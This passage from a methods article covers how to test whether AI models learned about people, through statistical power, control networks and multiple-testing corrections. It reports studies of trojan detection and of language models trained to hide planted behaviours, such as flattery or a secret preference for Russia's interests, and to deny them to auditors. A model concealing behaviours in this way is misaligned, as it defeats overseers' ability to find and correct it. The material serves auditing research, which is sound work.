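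Five networks per level are too few to establish that rate. A test that detects only 55% of such networks would still detect five out of five about 5% of the time. If a test detects 14 out of 14, the tester can be 95% confident that its true rate is above 80%.

The human games should be spread throughout training. Wei and colleagues found that the final model did not memorise texts planted only in the first quarter of training. Texts planted only in the last quarter left stronger traces than the same texts spread throughout. Adding the human games at the end would therefore make a test look more sensitive than it is.

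Training dozens of networks is expensive, but testers can plant many patterns in one network. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran several experiments of this kind in a single training run, and Wei and colleagues found that different kinds of planted text barely interfered with each other. Someone testing a chess model could invent 50 harmless habits, such as always choosing one of two equally good replies in a certain opening, and plant ten of them at each of five frequencies. This would show how common a habit must be before a test detects it, though human habits may be harder to detect because they are less consistent.

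Some models already contain planted material. *Apertus* (2025) describes a language model trained on book passages repeated between 1 and 128 times. *SolidMark* (2025) uses a similar method with an image generator, repeating some pictures as many as 2,000 times.

### How often testers find planted behaviour

The largest experiments on detecting planted behaviour come from computer security. In contests run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, teams had to tell clean models from models with a trojan, a hidden trigger that changes what the model does. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds with agents trained by reinforcement learning in simple game-like worlds. The average AUCs were 0.989, 0.947 and 0.950, counting only detectors that met a minimum standard. In a round with instruction-following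 language models, the detectors scored below 0.6.

Methods that worked on one type of model often failed on another, so a tester can't assume that a test validated on chess networks will work on DNA models. Detectors were also less accurate on more skilled agents in one of the game-like rounds, where they correctly judged 95% of the agents with lower average rewards and 85% of those with higher ones. The control models should therefore be about as capable as the model under test.

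The amount of poisoned data had mixed effects on detection. In a network-security round, detectors were right about 94% of the time on models with at least 15,000 poisoned data points and 62% of the time on models with fewer, although the round had only 48 models. In a Windows malware round, the poisoning rate made no clear difference.

Detection rates were lower when the testers had to work out what the behaviour was. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, across 56 language models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the tested model to continue. Wrong guesses didn't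 lower the score, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

The way a behaviour was planted strongly affected how often the investigator succeeded. With the best tool, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average across tools was 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely. Social knowledge picked up from ordinary data would develop diffusely, so a tester should plant it in more than one way and report the lowest detection rate.

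*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method that might suit models that can't use language. The method trains a small part of a model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, which can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the tester doesn't know what triggers it. The prompts might be chess positions, but the published experiments used language models in controlled settings.

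### How many positions a test needs

Suppose a self-taught program matches 40% of human moves and the model under test matches 41%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of independent positions needed for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.40 and 0.41, the result is 7.85 × 0.4819 / 0.0001, or about 38,000. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple it.

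Positions from the same game aren't independent, since they share the players and often the plans. If each game supplies m positions and the results within a game have a correlation of ρ, the tester needs to multiply n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's test sets had about 50 positions per game. Even a within-game correlation of 0.02 would give a design effect of 1.98, nearly doubling the required sample size. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of coding models with 13 repeats per task, the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, 13 repeats provide little more information than one.

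Scoring both models on the same positions usually reduces the number of positions needed, because a position that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) gives the general formula. If the two models' results vary equally and have a correlation of r, this pairing multiplies the number needed by 1 − r.

In published results, the Maia chess models for players rated 1700 and 1900 chose the same move in 77% of positions. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only the other 23% can produce a difference in accuracy. Detecting a one-percentage-point difference between two such models therefore takes at most 7.85 × 0.23 / 0.0001, or about 18,000 shared positions.

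| Design | Positions needed |
|---|---|
| Different, independent positions | 38,000 for each model |
| Different positions, 50 per game, ρ = 0.02 | 75,000 for each model |
| Same independent positions, 77% agreement | at most 18,000 for both |
| Same positions, 50 per game, ρ = 0.02, 77% agreement | at most 36,000 for both |

The last row applies the correlation of 0.02 to the differences between the models' results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives sample sizes for paired and clustered questions, and *evalci* (2026) is a software library that does such calculations.

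Belief tests need far fewer items because the differences are larger. If guessing gets both members of a matched pair right 25% of the time and the model gets both right 50% of the time, about 26 independent pairs are enough. The pairs should come from different stories, because 26 versions of the story about Sally's marble would be closer to one independent item than to 26.

The tester needs several networks of each kind to attribute a difference between them to human data. With only two networks, testing hundreds of thousands of positions can show that these two differ by one point, but retraining one of them on the same data might also produce a one-point difference.

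### Many tests and fixed thresholds

A tester who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a model that knows nothing about people has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's procedure corrects for this. The tester orders the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. In the chess example, the tester would need about 72,000 independent positions per model, up from 38,000, to have 80% power at the strictest step.

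The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Holm's because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results, not the chance of having any. If five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.3, Holm counts two as positive and Benjamini-Hochberg counts four. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for leads to follow up, while Holm is better for a claim that a model has learned about people. Either correction has to cover every test the tester ran, including those that found nothing.

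The tester should also fix the pass mark before seeing the unknown model's score, and could simply use the highest score among the human-free control models. Another human-free model of the same kind would then have a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding the mark by luck if there are five controls, or 1 in 20 if there are 19. Dorna and colleagues instead chose the threshold that classified their 60 models most accurately, which treats false alarms and missed knowledge as equally bad. If a safety plan depends on a model's ignorance of people, failing to detect knowledge is worse than a false alarm, so the tester might choose a mark that detects 95% of the exposed models and accept more false alarms.

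### When results disagree

The tests measure different things, so a model may pass some and fail others. The table lists several combinations of passes and failures, with the most likely explanation for each, based on the experiments in earlier sections, and a test that could check that explanation.

| Results | Likeliest explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts human moves well, fails belief tests | It learned habits without tracking beliefs, or can't handle the belief test's format | Run the control items about hidden objects, then a belief test in a format the model can use |
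| Passes belief tests, predicts people no better than the baseline | It learned about agents in general | Test several human habits that the game doesn't favour |
| Matches many human moves, but has no peak at any skill level | It plays well | Score only mistakes, especially those of weaker players |
| A probe finds what another agent saw, but the model's moves ignore it | The model doesn't use the information, or can't turn it into a move | Use an easier action with the same payoff |
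| Fails with examples in the prompt, passes with a trained adapter | The adapter supplied the answer | Repeat with random answers and an untrained copy of the model |
| Compresses English well, fails matched social passages | It learned spelling and grammar | Try matched physical passages |
| The unknown model and the human-free controls all pass | The test measures skill or general pattern-finding | Redesign the test and check it on the controls again |

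When a model predicts moves well but fails the belief tests, the control models help decide between the two explanations. They provide a measured detection rate for the Bayesian calculation, which relied on a guessed rate when applied earlier to failed encodings. If the belief test detects 90% of control models that can track beliefs and wrongly passes 5% of those that can't, a failure lowers the estimated probability that the model can track beliefs from 50% to about 10%. If the test detects far fewer, the tester should find a better format before drawing any conclusion about the model.

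### Reporting that nothing turned up

When a test gives a negative result, the tester should report how much knowledge the test could have missed. The result is too weak to support the conclusion that "the model shows no knowledge of people."

With 5,000 independent positions per model and accuracies near 40%, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.7 percentage points. If the positions come from 100 games, with a correlation of 0.02 between positions from the same game, the detectable difference rises to 3.9 points. In the study of coding models, changing the wording of feedback appeared to improve one model's score by 27.6 points, but the study reports that the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was 34.9 points, so it could neither show an effect of 27.6 points nor rule one out.

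A confidence interval shows which advantages the data rule out. Suppose the model in the 100-game test beats its baseline by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.1 to 3.3. A 2-point advantage from knowing about people is still quite possible. If a safety plan allows an advantage of at most 1 point, this test hasn't shown that the model is safe, even though it found no significant difference. The tester should set the largest acceptable advantage before testing and collect enough games for the whole interval to fall below it.

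Control networks trained on known shares of human games make a test's detection limit easier to understand. A tester might report that the model showed no significant advantage over its baseline, and that the same test detected 14 of 14 control networks trained on 10% human games but only 3 of 14 trained on 1%. These results would mean that the model probably didn't learn from a large share of human games, but could have learned from a small one.

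That limit applies only to models like the controls. Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorised texts after fewer repetitions, and that the same number of copies left weaker traces in a larger training set. A limit measured on small chess networks could therefore be too high or too low for a large one. The report should state the control models' size and amount of training data, and when and how the human games entered their training.
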